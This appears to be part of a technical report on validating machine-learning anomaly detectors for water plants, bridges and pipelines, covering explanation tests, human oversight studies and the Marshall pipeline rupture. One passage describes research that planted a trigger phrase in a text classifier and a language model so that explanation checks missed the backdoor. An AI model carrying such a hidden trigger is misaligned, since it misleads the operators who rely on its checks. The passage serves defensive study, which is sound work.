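| Detection rate | Planted faults, or inspection of unflagged assets | Kinds of fault that nobody planted or found |
| Calibration of fault probabilities | Inspections at high and low stated probabilities | Errors in ranges with few inspections |

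Precision takes little extra work to measure, because crews investigate alarms anyway. Missed faults are much harder to count. If a water company inspects 299 pipes chosen at random from those with no alarm and finds no leaks, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of such pipes are leaking. Planted faults, such as an opened hydrant, give more information per visit.

### When to revalidate or withdraw a model

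An owner should set the limits for these checks before deployment, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the model. A detector that makes a decision every minute with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms a week. If false alarms were independent, more than 130 in a week would be very unlikely. But they come in clusters, so the limit should be based on how much the weekly count has varied in the past, including in cold weeks.

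Some events call for new tests even if every chart looks normal:

- The asset has changed. After work such as the strengthening of the KW51 bridge, the owner needs new normal data and a new threshold.
- Someone has replaced, moved or recalibrated a sensor. A short comparison of old and new readings may be enough if the sensor is one of many.
- Live data have left the operating range. Operators should use manual checks until the data return or someone tests the wider range.
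- An engineer has changed the model, its reference or its threshold. The new version needs the same tests as the old one.

For that last case, the owner should keep recordings of past faults, attacks and planted leaks, and test each new version on them before it goes live. How well a model fits normal data is a poor guide to how well it detects faults and attacks. Shi and colleagues added a small component to GDN that cut its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27%. Average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they recalculated the reference for the changed model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old reference. Automatic hourly updates make such testing impractical, so it is better to update safety-critical assets on a schedule, with a person's approval.

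A missed fault is more serious. Suppose a model qualified with 29 detections in 29 trials, then missed a leak of the same size that an inspector later found. Its record is 29 out of 30, which fails the test. To pass the 46-trial version, which allows one miss, the model would have to detect 16 more planted leaks in a row. Strictly, it would need a few more than that, because the owner is extending the test after seeing its result.

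Until then, the owner should withdraw the model from any decision that depends on finding such leaks and bring back the inspections it replaced. The owner should do the same if the false alarm rate stays above its limit and nobody can explain why, or if the reference is out of date and no confirmed normal data exist to replace it. The model can keep running with its alarms hidden from operators, so that engineers can collect the data they need to requalify it.

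## Testing whether explanations are faithful and useful

Engineers want to know what a model reacted to when they are deciding whether to withdraw it or where to look after an alarm. Developers often add an explanation, usually a ranked list of sensors or a coloured area on an image. Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick told Communications of the ACM that the lack of explanations is a major barrier to using machine learning detectors in real systems.

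An explanation needs three separate checks:

- Fidelity: it matches what the model actually computed.
- Physical agreement: it matches what is happening to the asset.
- Usefulness: engineers make better decisions with it than without it.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being correct about the damage or useful to an inspector. Suppose a crack detector flags a photograph because of a rust stain near the crack. A heatmap that highlights the stain correctly shows what the model relied on, but it doesn't mark the crack. It might still help an inspector who searches the surrounding steel, but one who sees only rust might dismiss the alarm.

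### How SHAP divides a score between sensors

SHAP, a widely used method, compares the model's output for the actual sensor readings with its output for typical ones, and divides the difference among the sensors. The table gives made-up anomaly scores for a bridge with one strain gauge and one vibration sensor.

| Readings given to the model | Anomaly score |
|---|---:|
| Both typical | 0.10 |
| Actual strain, typical vibration | 0.30 |
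| Typical strain, actual vibration | 0.20 |
| Both actual | 0.80 |

Switching strain from typical to actual raises the score by 0.20 if vibration is still typical, and by 0.60 if vibration has already been switched. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

strain share = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.20)] = 0.40

vibration share = ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.30)] = 0.30

The shares always add up to the whole difference, here 0.70, but they don't show that 0.40 of it appears only when both readings are unusual together. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticises SHAP and similar methods for emphasising individual inputs in this way. In a water plant, a running pump and a steady tank level may each be normal but together point to an attack.

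The exact calculation needs every combination of actual and typical readings, which is over a million for 20 sensors. Software usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations, although exact shortcuts exist for linear models and decision trees. Some combinations are physically impossible, such as a pump at full speed with no flow, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

### Deletion and stability tests

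A deletion test checks fidelity by replacing the input that the explanation ranks highest with its typical value. In the example, replacing the strain reading lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.20, while replacing the vibration reading lowers it only to 0.30, so SHAP ranked the two correctly. With many sensors, a tester replaces the readings in ranked order and checks whether the score falls faster than it does in random order. Deletion creates impossible combinations of readings, so a poor result may reflect a flaw in the test rather than in the explanation.

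A stability test checks whether the explanation changes when the input or the training data change slightly. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* compares a model's average attributions φ with a reference set φ₀:

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of attributions, so S is 0 if they have the same proportions. The proposed limit is 0.20. In the two-sensor example, a change from (0.40, 0.30) to (0.50, 0) gives an S of exactly 0.20, so the limit would allow one of the two sensors to drop out of the explanation. An owner with few sensors therefore needs a stricter limit.

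Models trained on little data tend to have less stable explanations. When the researchers cut a text classifier's training set from 4,000 messages to 300, S rose from 0.13 to 0.33, although conformal coverage stayed above its limit. Stability is not evidence of fidelity, because a method that listed the same sensors for every alarm would be perfectly stable.

### Comparing explanations with known attacks

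Attack data from water plants allow a stricter test, because the testers know which component they manipulated. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used the SWaT and WADI testbeds and a simulated chemical plant. Using the readings at the moment of the alarm, they ranked the components once by the detector's prediction error for each component and once by SHAP. The table shows the results for three types of neural network. An average rank of 19% means the manipulated component was, on average, 19% of the way down the list.

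| Detector | Ranked first by error | In top ten by error | Average rank by error | Average rank by SHAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN | 39% | 68% | 19% | 22% |
| GRU | 30% | 72% | 14% | 19% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% | 17% | 21% |

The top-ranked component was usually the wrong one, and SHAP did slightly worse than sorting the errors. Earlier studies had reported better results, but on far fewer attacks.

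Timing explains part of the problem. In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which shut down the reverse osmosis stage. One detector took over 100 seconds to raise an alarm, and by then many other readings had moved away from their predicted values. Alarms in the first seconds of an attack are also a problem, because most of the data the model is using are still normal.

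When Fung and colleagues supplied data that began exactly when the attack did, SHAP's average rank improved to 14–17%, about the same as sorting by error. LEMNA, an attribution method designed for security, reached 8–11%, and did almost as well on attacks that the detectors had missed, at 11–14%. An operator doesn't know when an attack began, so these figures are more relevant to a later investigation than to a live alarm. Small manipulations were the hardest to trace, and the attribution methods did worst on components with a few fixed states, such as valves that are open or closed.

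A more recent method has not solved the problem. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives results for 24 of the SWaT attacks numbered up to 29. In ten of them, none of the manipulated components was among the method's top three.

The rankings can still save time. In a plant with 50 components, an average rank of 14% puts the right component about seventh, compared with about 25th in a random order. A control room would therefore do better to show operators a ranked list than a single cause.

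A wrong ranking also doesn't show whether the model or the explanation is at fault, which only a fidelity test can determine. If the detector reacted to a downstream flow meter, an explanation that points to the meter is faithful, even though the attacker changed a valve.

### A thesis on the Z24 bridge

Damage to a bridge is harder to locate because a weakened part changes how the whole structure vibrates. In a master's thesis at the University of Vaasa, *Explainable Deep Learning for Structural Health Monitoring in Smart City Infrastructure*, Yusuf (2026) tested explanations on data from the Z24 bridge, where engineers lowered a pier in stages. Yusuf trained neural networks to reconstruct the healthy bridge's vibration spectra and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

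With the pier 80 mm lower, AUROC was above 0.95 in all nine measurement zones, with an average of 0.987. But a high AUROC again did not guarantee detection at strict thresholds. In the weakest zone, where AUROC was 0.953, the network caught no damaged windows at either of the two stricter alarm thresholds. The data also cover only 36 days, so the scores do not show how well the networks would work in frost.

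The networks' inputs were 1,540 narrow frequency measurements, too many for an engineer to interpret. Yusuf therefore calculated 92 features more familiar to engineers, such as the strongest frequency at each sensor, and trained a surrogate, a simpler model made of decision trees, to predict the network's anomaly score from them. Yusuf then applied SHAP to the surrogate, and accepted the explanations only if the surrogate's R², the share of variation in the network's scores that it reproduced, was at least 0.70. The table gives the results for one zone, where healthy windows had an average anomaly score of 0.080.

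| Pier settlement | Average score of damaged windows | Surrogate R² |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 mm | 0.208 | 0.62 |
| 40 mm | 0.146 | 0.51 |
| 80 mm | 0.275 | 0.79 |
| 95 mm | 0.317 | 0.75 |

Yusuf concludes that explanations are reliable only at 80 mm of settlement or more. This is a useful warning, because owners most need an explanation while damage is still small. But the 80 mm limit is imprecise, because Yusuf tested nothing between 40 and 80 mm, and a cut-off of 0.60 would have accepted the explanations at 20 mm. R² also tends to rise when healthy and damaged scores are further apart, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size. In the table, R² broadly follows the average damaged score.

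It is also unclear how well the networks detect small settlements. The thesis's detection figures for 20 and 40 mm are identical to those for two other zones at 80 mm, which suggests a labelling error.

In all four zones that Yusuf examined, the most important sensor measured sideways vibration at mid-span, not vibration near the lowered pier. Yusuf interprets this as settlement redistributing bending along the whole bridge, which is plausible, but Yusuf proposed it after seeing the result. A stronger test would use an engineering model to predict which sensors should change before running SHAP. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) compares two explanation methods with the physical meaning of each fault in a benchmark chemical plant, where each fault's definition suggests what to expect.

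### A theorem about what test data cannot show

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis argue in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a model needs explanations even when its test results are good. They prove a separation theorem showing that two models can agree on every measure calculated from test inputs, correct labels and model outputs, yet differ in how they reach their outputs and in how well they work later. The difference in fidelity can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the later loss of accuracy can be any amount below 50 percentage points.

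The proof constructs such a pair of models. Suppose a bridge monitor receives x, the deviation of a strain gauge from its expected reading, and v, an ice sensor that reads 1 when the deck is icy and 0 otherwise. Two models raise an alarm when their score is above zero:

score A = x − 3

score B = x − 3 − 5v

1. All the test data come from the summer, so v is always 0. The models give identical scores for every record, and therefore have the same accuracy, AUROC, calibration and conformal coverage.
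2. Their weights differ. Model A gives x and v weights of 1 and 0, while the sizes of model B's weights are 1 and 5. Fidelity here means the cosine similarity to model A's weights, which is 1 for model A and 1/√26, or about 0.20, for model B. A larger weight on the ice sensor would bring it closer to zero.
3. In winter, v is sometimes 1. A fault with a deviation of 6 then scores 3 in model A, which raises an alarm, and −2 in model B, which does not. If 30% of winter records are faults on icy days with deviations between 3 and 8, and the models agree on all the others, model B's accuracy is 30 percentage points lower.

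Therefore, no statistical test on the summer data can distinguish the models better than chance. The researchers checked the construction on simulated data with 12 inputs. Both models were 82.4% accurate on the test data, but the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9% once the unused input became active. The researchers also proved an approximate version of the result for an input that varies slightly in the test data.

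### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that such a pair can exist, but it does not establish how often real monitoring models contain a hidden weight of this kind. It also covers only evidence gathered before conditions change. A single winter record with a known fault could expose model B, and so could the drift checks that operators run after deployment.

An owner who has only a model's results on the original test data cannot certify it against this failure before deployment. The researchers extend this conclusion to any owner without access to the model's internals, but an owner who can send artificial readings to the vendor's software can set the ice sensor to 1 and see the alarm disappear. Owners can easily find inputs that need this check by listing every channel that stayed constant during testing. A harmful combination of inputs that each vary normally would be much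 harder to guess.

The fidelity measure distinguishes the two models because it compares their weights. SHAP would give both models the same explanation on the summer data. For a linear model, an input's SHAP share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its reading and its average. The ice sensor's reading and average are both 0 in the summer data, so its share is −5 × (0 − 0) = 0. To find the difference between the models, an engineer would have to read the weights directly or test the model with ice present.

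The paper's experiments show a similar weakness. In one, the researchers planted a rare phrase in a text classifier's training messages, so that adding the phrase to a message changed its classification. As they planted more copies, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on the validation data improved from 73% to 89%. The explanation measure S rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below the paper's limit of 0.20, so the attacked model would have passed. In a second experiment, with a language model, the explanations for clean text did not reveal the planted phrase.

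The paper's infrastructure example does not test explanations. It uses satellite radar data on 17 bridges near Kyiv that were damaged in the war. The researchers used a simple threshold to classify ten as damaged, and referred two of these for inspection because the pre-war data were unreliable. Taking data quality into account was sensible, but the theorem's practical value for bridge monitoring remains untested.

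### Inspectors with and without explanations

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves decisions. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this with workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker checked 200 product images for defects with the help of an AI quality score. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

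| Result | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects detected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The heatmaps did not slow the workers down. Without them, the workers were less accurate than the AI alone (95.6% balanced accuracy), partly because they overruled it when it was right.

A second trial, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions, had more mixed results. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% by reducing false alarms, but the share of lesions detected stayed at 90.4%. Radiologists with heatmaps also overruled slightly fewer of the AI's wrong predictions (50.8%, compared with 57.7% for those without). An explanation can therefore improve average performance without helping people catch the model's mistakes.

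Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, looked more closely at wrong explanations. In the second of two laboratory experiments, 30 people searched images of chocolate bars for fractures. A simulated AI told them whether each image contained a fault, and in half of the experiment it also marked the supposed location with a box. The table gives the participants' error rates.

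| Case | Without box | With box shown for faults |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI correctly reports a fault, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI correctly reports a fault, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI misses the fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| AI reports a fault in a sound product | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| AI correctly reports no fault | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Eye tracking helps to explain why misplaced boxes led people to reject the AI's correct reports of a fault. The participants checked the marked area, found nothing wrong there and spent less time searching the rest of the image. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these cases, compared with 75% without a box.

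Across the whole experiment, the boxes roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. For faults that the AI reports correctly, a well-placed box prevents about 31 errors per 100 images and a misplaced one causes about 25. The boxes therefore reduce errors overall if fewer than about 55% are misplaced. In the water plant tests by Fung and colleagues, the top-ranked component was wrong in 61–76% of detected attacks. Chocolate inspection differs from running a water plant, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that naming only the top-ranked component could cause more errors than it prevents.

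The average can also hide errors concentrated in one type of fault. If the boxes are correct for most defects but always misplaced for one type of crack, inspectors may regularly miss that type. Evaluators should therefore report how often explanations are misplaced for each type of fault, and how people perform in those cases.

### Explanations in words

In manufacturing interviews for *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022), interviewees said that operators generally prefer an explanation of two or three sentences to graphs and dashboards, while process engineers need more detail.

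An explanation's content matters as well as its length. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) describes a study in which 45 people helped an automated system recover from failures. Explanations that only described the failed action helped them identify it, but did not significantly help them find a solution. Explanations that also described the surrounding circumstances did significantly help them find one. In a water plant, "pump 3 is abnormal" would probably help an operator less than "pump 3 is running but there is no flow downstream".

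A language model can explain an unusual reading in plain language, but it can also write a convincing explanation that names the wrong cause. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a system in which conventional detectors first attribute the reading to the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, or leave the cause undetermined. The language model then puts that decision and its evidence into two or three sentences, and a set of rules can reject the text before an operator sees it. This limits invented causes, but the explanation will still be wrong if the detectors are.

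People can find an explanation helpful and still reach the wrong verdict, so a test needs to check their verdicts as well as ask whether the explanation helped. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counted an explanation as misleading when both happened. In its study with 32 people and photographs of industrial products, explanations were misleading in 11.7% and 18.4% of responses for two systems that explained their findings in generated text, and in 3.1% for a model that scores named visual concepts and then calculates its prediction from those scores.

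### Interpretable models or proven reliability

That last model is inherently interpretable, meaning that people can follow its calculation directly. Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Their main advantage is that they don't need a separate explanation method or surrogate, which could misrepresent the calculation.

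Interpretable models can be as accurate as other models. In Yusuf's thesis, principal component analysis (PCA) with 50 components had an AUROC of 1.000 at 20, 40 and 80 mm of settlement, at least as good as the neural network. Yusuf prefers the network because the SHAP procedure can be applied to its scores, while the principal components have no clear physical meaning. But the procedure should also work with PCA's scores, because its surrogate model needs only anomaly scores and the 92 features.

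KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a detector that learns relationships only between physically connected components. It uses fewer parameters than other detectors and performs about as well as the leading ones. Another option is a set of rules, such as "the tank level must rise when the inlet is open and the outlet is closed". The broken rule shows why the alarm was raised, but writing good rules takes time and detailed knowledge of the plant.

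People can also miss a problem in a model they can read. Model B's fault is obvious because the model has only two weights, but Yan's linear bridge detector uses 810 patterns across 20,000 pixels, far too many for an engineer to check by eye.

Others put proven reliability first. One person interviewed for *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* thought a well-validated model could be used without being inherently transparent, as long as engineers could inspect it through graphs and dashboards. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on blind trials with real flaws. Finding 29 of 29 planted leaks is much stronger evidence that a model detects leaks than a plausible heatmap is.

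The case for judging a model by its reliability alone is stronger when every alarm calls for the same response, such as closing a valve, because the operator does not need to know which sensor caused the alarm. It is weaker when a crew has to find the fault in a large network, or when the trial left out conditions that will occur in use. Explanations can help with both problems, but only after they have passed their own tests. If a simple model detects faults as well as a complex one on the owner's data, the simple model is the better choice because engineers have less to check.

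## Human oversight and accountability

A detector can find a leak and explain it correctly, but the damage continues until someone closes a valve or sends a crew. The owner therefore has to test the people who respond to alarms and the procedures they follow, as well as the model.

### Measuring the team

Four measures cover most of what a control room does with a model's outputs:

- Time from detection to action runs from the first alarm for a fault to the first step that limits the damage. The slowest cases matter more than the average.
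- Correct alarms acted on is the share of alarms for real faults that get the right response within a set time.
- Wrong outputs overruled covers false alarms that staff dismiss and missed faults that they find by other means. The two need separate counts.
- Workload is the number of alarms per operator per hour, along with the other tasks the operator has at the time.

*How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, a review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), lists five criteria for deploying AI in critical infrastructure. One of them is the delay from detection to containment, which is a version of the first measure.

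*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual terms for two mistakes staff can make when a model is wrong. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the model did not flag. False alarms can also lead staff to stop using a model that is often right.

A simple formula combines the model and the team. Let d be the model's detection rate, a the share of correct alarms that staff act on in time, and m the share of missed faults that staff find in time without an alarm:

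share of faults handled in time = d × a + (1 − d) × m

If a model detects 95% of faults, and the team handles 80% of detected faults and 30% of missed faults in time, the team handles 77.5% of all faults in time. Raising the detection rate, the only one of these figures that a vendor's test can measure, to 99% would increase the total only to 79.5%. Keeping the original model and handling 95% of detected faults in time would increase it to about 92%.

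Real faults are too rare to measure a and m from daily work alone, so owners need exercises with planted faults. Showing a 90% success rate with 95% confidence takes at least 29 such exercises, and few control rooms could run that many in a year, so most results will be rough.

### The Marshall pipeline rupture

In July 2010 an oil pipeline operated by Enbridge ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, and control room staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. The leak detection software compared measured flows with those from a physical model of the pipeline and used no machine learning, but the staff had the same task as operators who supervise an AI detector. The table is based on *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

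| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 pm | The pipe ruptures during a planned shutdown, and three pressure and pump station alarms appear |
| About 6:01 pm | The software raises a severe leak alarm, which an analyst attributes to column separation |
| 8:00–8:30 pm | The shift changes, and nobody tells the new shift lead about the leak alarm |
| 26 July, 4:04–5:03 am | Staff restart the line and receive repeated leak alarms |
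| 7:20–7:52 am | Staff restart it again and receive more |
| 10:16 am | A regional manager sees no need to send someone to walk the line, and accepts a third restart |
| 11:17 am | A gas utility worker reports oil in a creek |

Column separation is a bubble of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe is too low. It produces readings similar to a leak's, and the usual remedy is to pump in more oil. Here the two restarts added about 683,000 gallons, or 81% of the oil released.

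Anyone scoring the software would have counted the rupture as a successful detection, with a delay of about three minutes. False alarms on this pipeline were also rare. In the previous year, staff had attributed only three of its leak alarms to column separation, none of them near Marshall.

The control room also ran many other pipelines, however, where leak alarms were more common. Analysts took an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per shift in 2010, and one analyst said that three in five were due to column separation. Operators had therefore learned to expect a harmless cause even on a line where such alarms were unusual, which an owner would miss by measuring precision separately for each detector.

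The team measures give a very different picture from the software's score:

| Measure | Result at Marshall |
|---|---:|
| Detection delay of the leak software | About 3 minutes |
| Time from leak alarm to isolating the rupture | About 17 hours |
| Periods of leak alarms that staff treated as a leak | 0 of 3 |
| Restarts that staff stopped within the company's 10-minute limit | 0 of 2 |

The company's rules required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes. The two restarts lasted 59 and 32 minutes. At the average pumping rate, two ten-minute restarts would have added about 150,000 gallons instead of 683,000. The rules also called for a field check after the first failed attempt, which might have prevented the second restart.

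### Which warning signs were visible beforehand

Ordinary records could have revealed some of these weaknesses, although hindsight makes any failure look easy to predict. An operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. Checking how long past restarts had continued with unresolved alarms would have shown this before anything leaked.

The limit came from a 1991 spill, when the same company's control room attributed alarms to column separation and instrument error and pumped for over an hour into a ruptured line. Safety expert Richard Kuprewicz said in InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that he and others had been pressing the US government for better alarm management. Stronger rules would make pipeline companies track the alarms they receive and how they respond.

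Owners should count the alarms whose cause someone has confirmed, because a count of open alarms can hide a leak. At Marshall, the first leak alarm cleared itself within minutes because the software raises no alarm once the oil stops flowing. A chart of open alarms would then have shown no problem.

Exercises could have exposed other weaknesses, but only if the whole team took part. Enbridge mostly trained its operators individually, with instructors playing their colleagues. During the accident, the operator and shift lead relied on the analyst's view that the alarm was false, and the on-call supervisor deferred to the analyst too. The analyst later told investigators that deciding whether there was a leak was the operator's job.

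Several people suspected a leak, including the operator restarting the line, who said "it looks like a leak", and a terminal operator, who raised the concern with both shift leads and the analyst. Operators had the authority to stop the flow. An exercise should therefore record whether a doubt leads to a physical check, and how long the check takes. It should also include a fault during a shutdown or just before a shift change, when an alarm is easiest to explain away or forget.

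### A control-room experiment with AI support

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested decision support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. One group had no special support. A second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth had both plus an AI system. The AI detected faults early, described their consequences and listed steps suited to the situation.

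Each volunteer handled a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and a cooling failure with an alarm flood. In the first two scenarios, the AI group reacted faster and restored normal pressure sooner than the third group. The share of people who failed the task did not differ significantly in either scenario, although the consequences were less severe in the second.

In the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any other measure. Alarm filtering seems to have helped more. The group with filtering alone failed less often than the group without it (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). The first result is weak because the researchers made 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance. With only about 20 people per group, the experiment could also have missed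 a moderate benefit from the AI.

The method may be more useful to an owner than the result. Amazu and colleagues took reaction time, recovery time, and the numbers of alarms silenced and procedures opened from the simulator's logs, and a real control system records similar data. But some of these counts are hard to interpret. The researchers treat frequent acknowledgements as a sign of good alarm management in one place and poor awareness in another. An owner should judge the response by what happened to the plant, and use the counts only to look for reasons.

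### When the advice is wrong

The experiment shows how operators use helpful advice, but not how they respond to wrong advice. Tests of wrong advice in control rooms seem to be rare, and the clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

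| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. This result somewhat overstates the harm, because it does not show how they would have rated the same images without help. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares the same people before and after AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

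Other studies find that people resist wrong advice fairly well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of legal cases caught most of the AI's mistakes, and correct advice helped more than incorrect advice hurt. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) were more often too cautious than too trusting. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%.

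But the quiz teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their own wrong answer, missing 64.5% of their chances to correct it. Something similar happened at Marshall, where the analyst's diagnosis fitted what the operators already expected. An exercise should therefore include cases where the model confirms a likely but wrong explanation, as well as cases where it contradicts the operator.

The tasks differ a great deal, so these figures cannot predict how often a water plant operator would follow wrong advice. They show that the rate depends on people's experience and existing beliefs, which is a good reason to test the operators who will use the model.

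### Reducing over-reliance

One way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the model's answer, and *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this worked. An operator could record a first diagnosis from the pressure and flow trends, then see the model's. At Marshall, this step might have led someone to check the elevation profile, which showed that column separation was unlikely because the land was so flat. Deciding first takes time, so it suits slow leaks and growing cracks better than burst mains.

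When a model passes uncertain cases to a person, the kind of help the person gets also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing them the model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right, but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. A control room might therefore do better to send the operator the sensor data for an uncertain case and withhold the model's guess.

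To find out whether people rely on a model too much, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the person's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose operators diagnose 100 alarms, and the model's diagnosis is wrong for 20. The operators' correct answers might look like this:

| Model's diagnosis | Alarms | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
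|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 80 |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but accuracy on the 20 alarms the model gets wrong falls from 70% to 40%. If those alarms include the most dangerous faults, the model may do more harm than good.

The person using a model can also affect its accuracy. The same review describes an experiment in which 20 people used ultrasound to scan the same five patients with AI support. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and biopsy recommendations did not improve. With so few patients, the range is very uncertain, but a crack detector that uses inspectors' photographs could have the same problem. Its validation should use photographs taken by the inspectors who will do the job.

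### Making accountability checkable

Accountability means that someone has to answer for each decision and can show how they made it. Most discussions of it in this field are still hypothetical. *Responsible AI in structural engineering* (2025), for example, covers accountability in AI-based structural monitoring through one of eight fictional cases. But an owner can turn the idea into six things to check:

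| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A named person for each decision | Ask everyone on a shift who can change the threshold, dismiss an alarm or stop the line, and compare the answers |
| Logs that allow an alarm to be reconstructed | Choose an old alarm at random and reproduce its score from the stored readings |
| Versioned data and models | Retrieve the exact model, reference data and threshold in use on a given day |
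| A stated use and its limits | Compare last month's operating conditions with the written operating range |
| Incident reporting | Compare the model's incident list with repair records and crews' reports |
| Power to suspend the model | Have the night shift suspend it without warning and go back to manual checks |

The last check needs a drill because formal authority to stop the flow may not be enough. The Marshall operators could stop it without fear of punishment, but they kept pumping on the advice of colleagues.

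Logs need to cover ordinary readings as well as alarms, since a missed fault triggers no alarm. Storing every score takes little space. A network of 1,000 sensors with one score a minute produces about 526 million scores a year, or about 10 GB at 20 bytes each. Raw vibration data take more, about 25 GB a year for a single accelerometer that records 200 readings a second at 4 bytes each. The owner should keep the raw data at least until the next inspection. If inspectors visit a bridge every two years and the software deletes readings after 90 days, nobody will be able to find out why the model missed a crack.

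Staff should not have to write most of these records. An operator who handles 30 alarms an hour and spends two minutes documenting each one has no time left to respond to them. The system can log readings, versions and times automatically, so the operator only has to enter a diagnosis and the evidence for it.

### Tracing a missed leak

A made-up case shows how these records work together. A water company uses a detector that should have at least a 90% chance of finding any leak above 2 litres a second within a day. On 24 March a resident reports water in a field. The pipe has been losing 3 litres a second since 3 March, or about 5.4 million litres, and the detector raised no alarm.

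1. The stored readings are complete, and the flow at night rose on 3 March. The sensors worked, and the conditions were within the operating range.
2. An engineer runs the archived model on the stored readings and gets the same scores as the log, with a maximum of 0.52. Nobody has altered the model without recording it.
3. The alarm threshold on that day was 0.60. The version history shows that it was 0.45 when the model passed its trial, so the leak would have raised an alarm at the original setting.
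4. The change record shows that the network manager approved the higher threshold on 12 February, after complaints about false alarms. Nobody tested the new setting on recordings of past leaks.
5. The operator's log for 5 March contains a note about high flow at night. The operator closed it because there was no alarm, which is an error of omission.

The manager is accountable for the untested change. The operator's mistake matters too, but it points to a training problem if other operators would have made it too. The vendor's model performed as it did in the trial.

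The company can also use the records to find other leaks. It can list every zone where the score has been between 0.45 and 0.60 since 12 February and send crews there first. Without stored scores, it would know only that the model had missed one leak.

Different records would point to a different person:

| What the records show | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| A sensor was frozen or missing | The maintenance manager |
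| The detector raised an alarm and nobody responded | The control room manager |
| The archived model gives a different score from the log | Whoever maintains the model, often the vendor |
| The score was below the tested threshold, with normal conditions and working sensors | Whoever approved the model for this use |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. A detector with a 90% detection rate misses one leak in ten even when everyone does their job. Whoever approved the detector accepted those misses and has to show that something else would catch the missed leaks before they did serious harm.

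### Third-party assurance

A company that checks its own records has an interest in finding nothing wrong. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose an outside review. They borrow a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. Their prototype has four parts:

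- A responsibility matrix sets out how far each group is involved at each stage, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring.
- An interview protocol gives the reviewer questions to ask each group about whether it met its responsibilities.
- A maturity matrix compares the process and its results with best practice.
- A report template includes recommendations for improvement.

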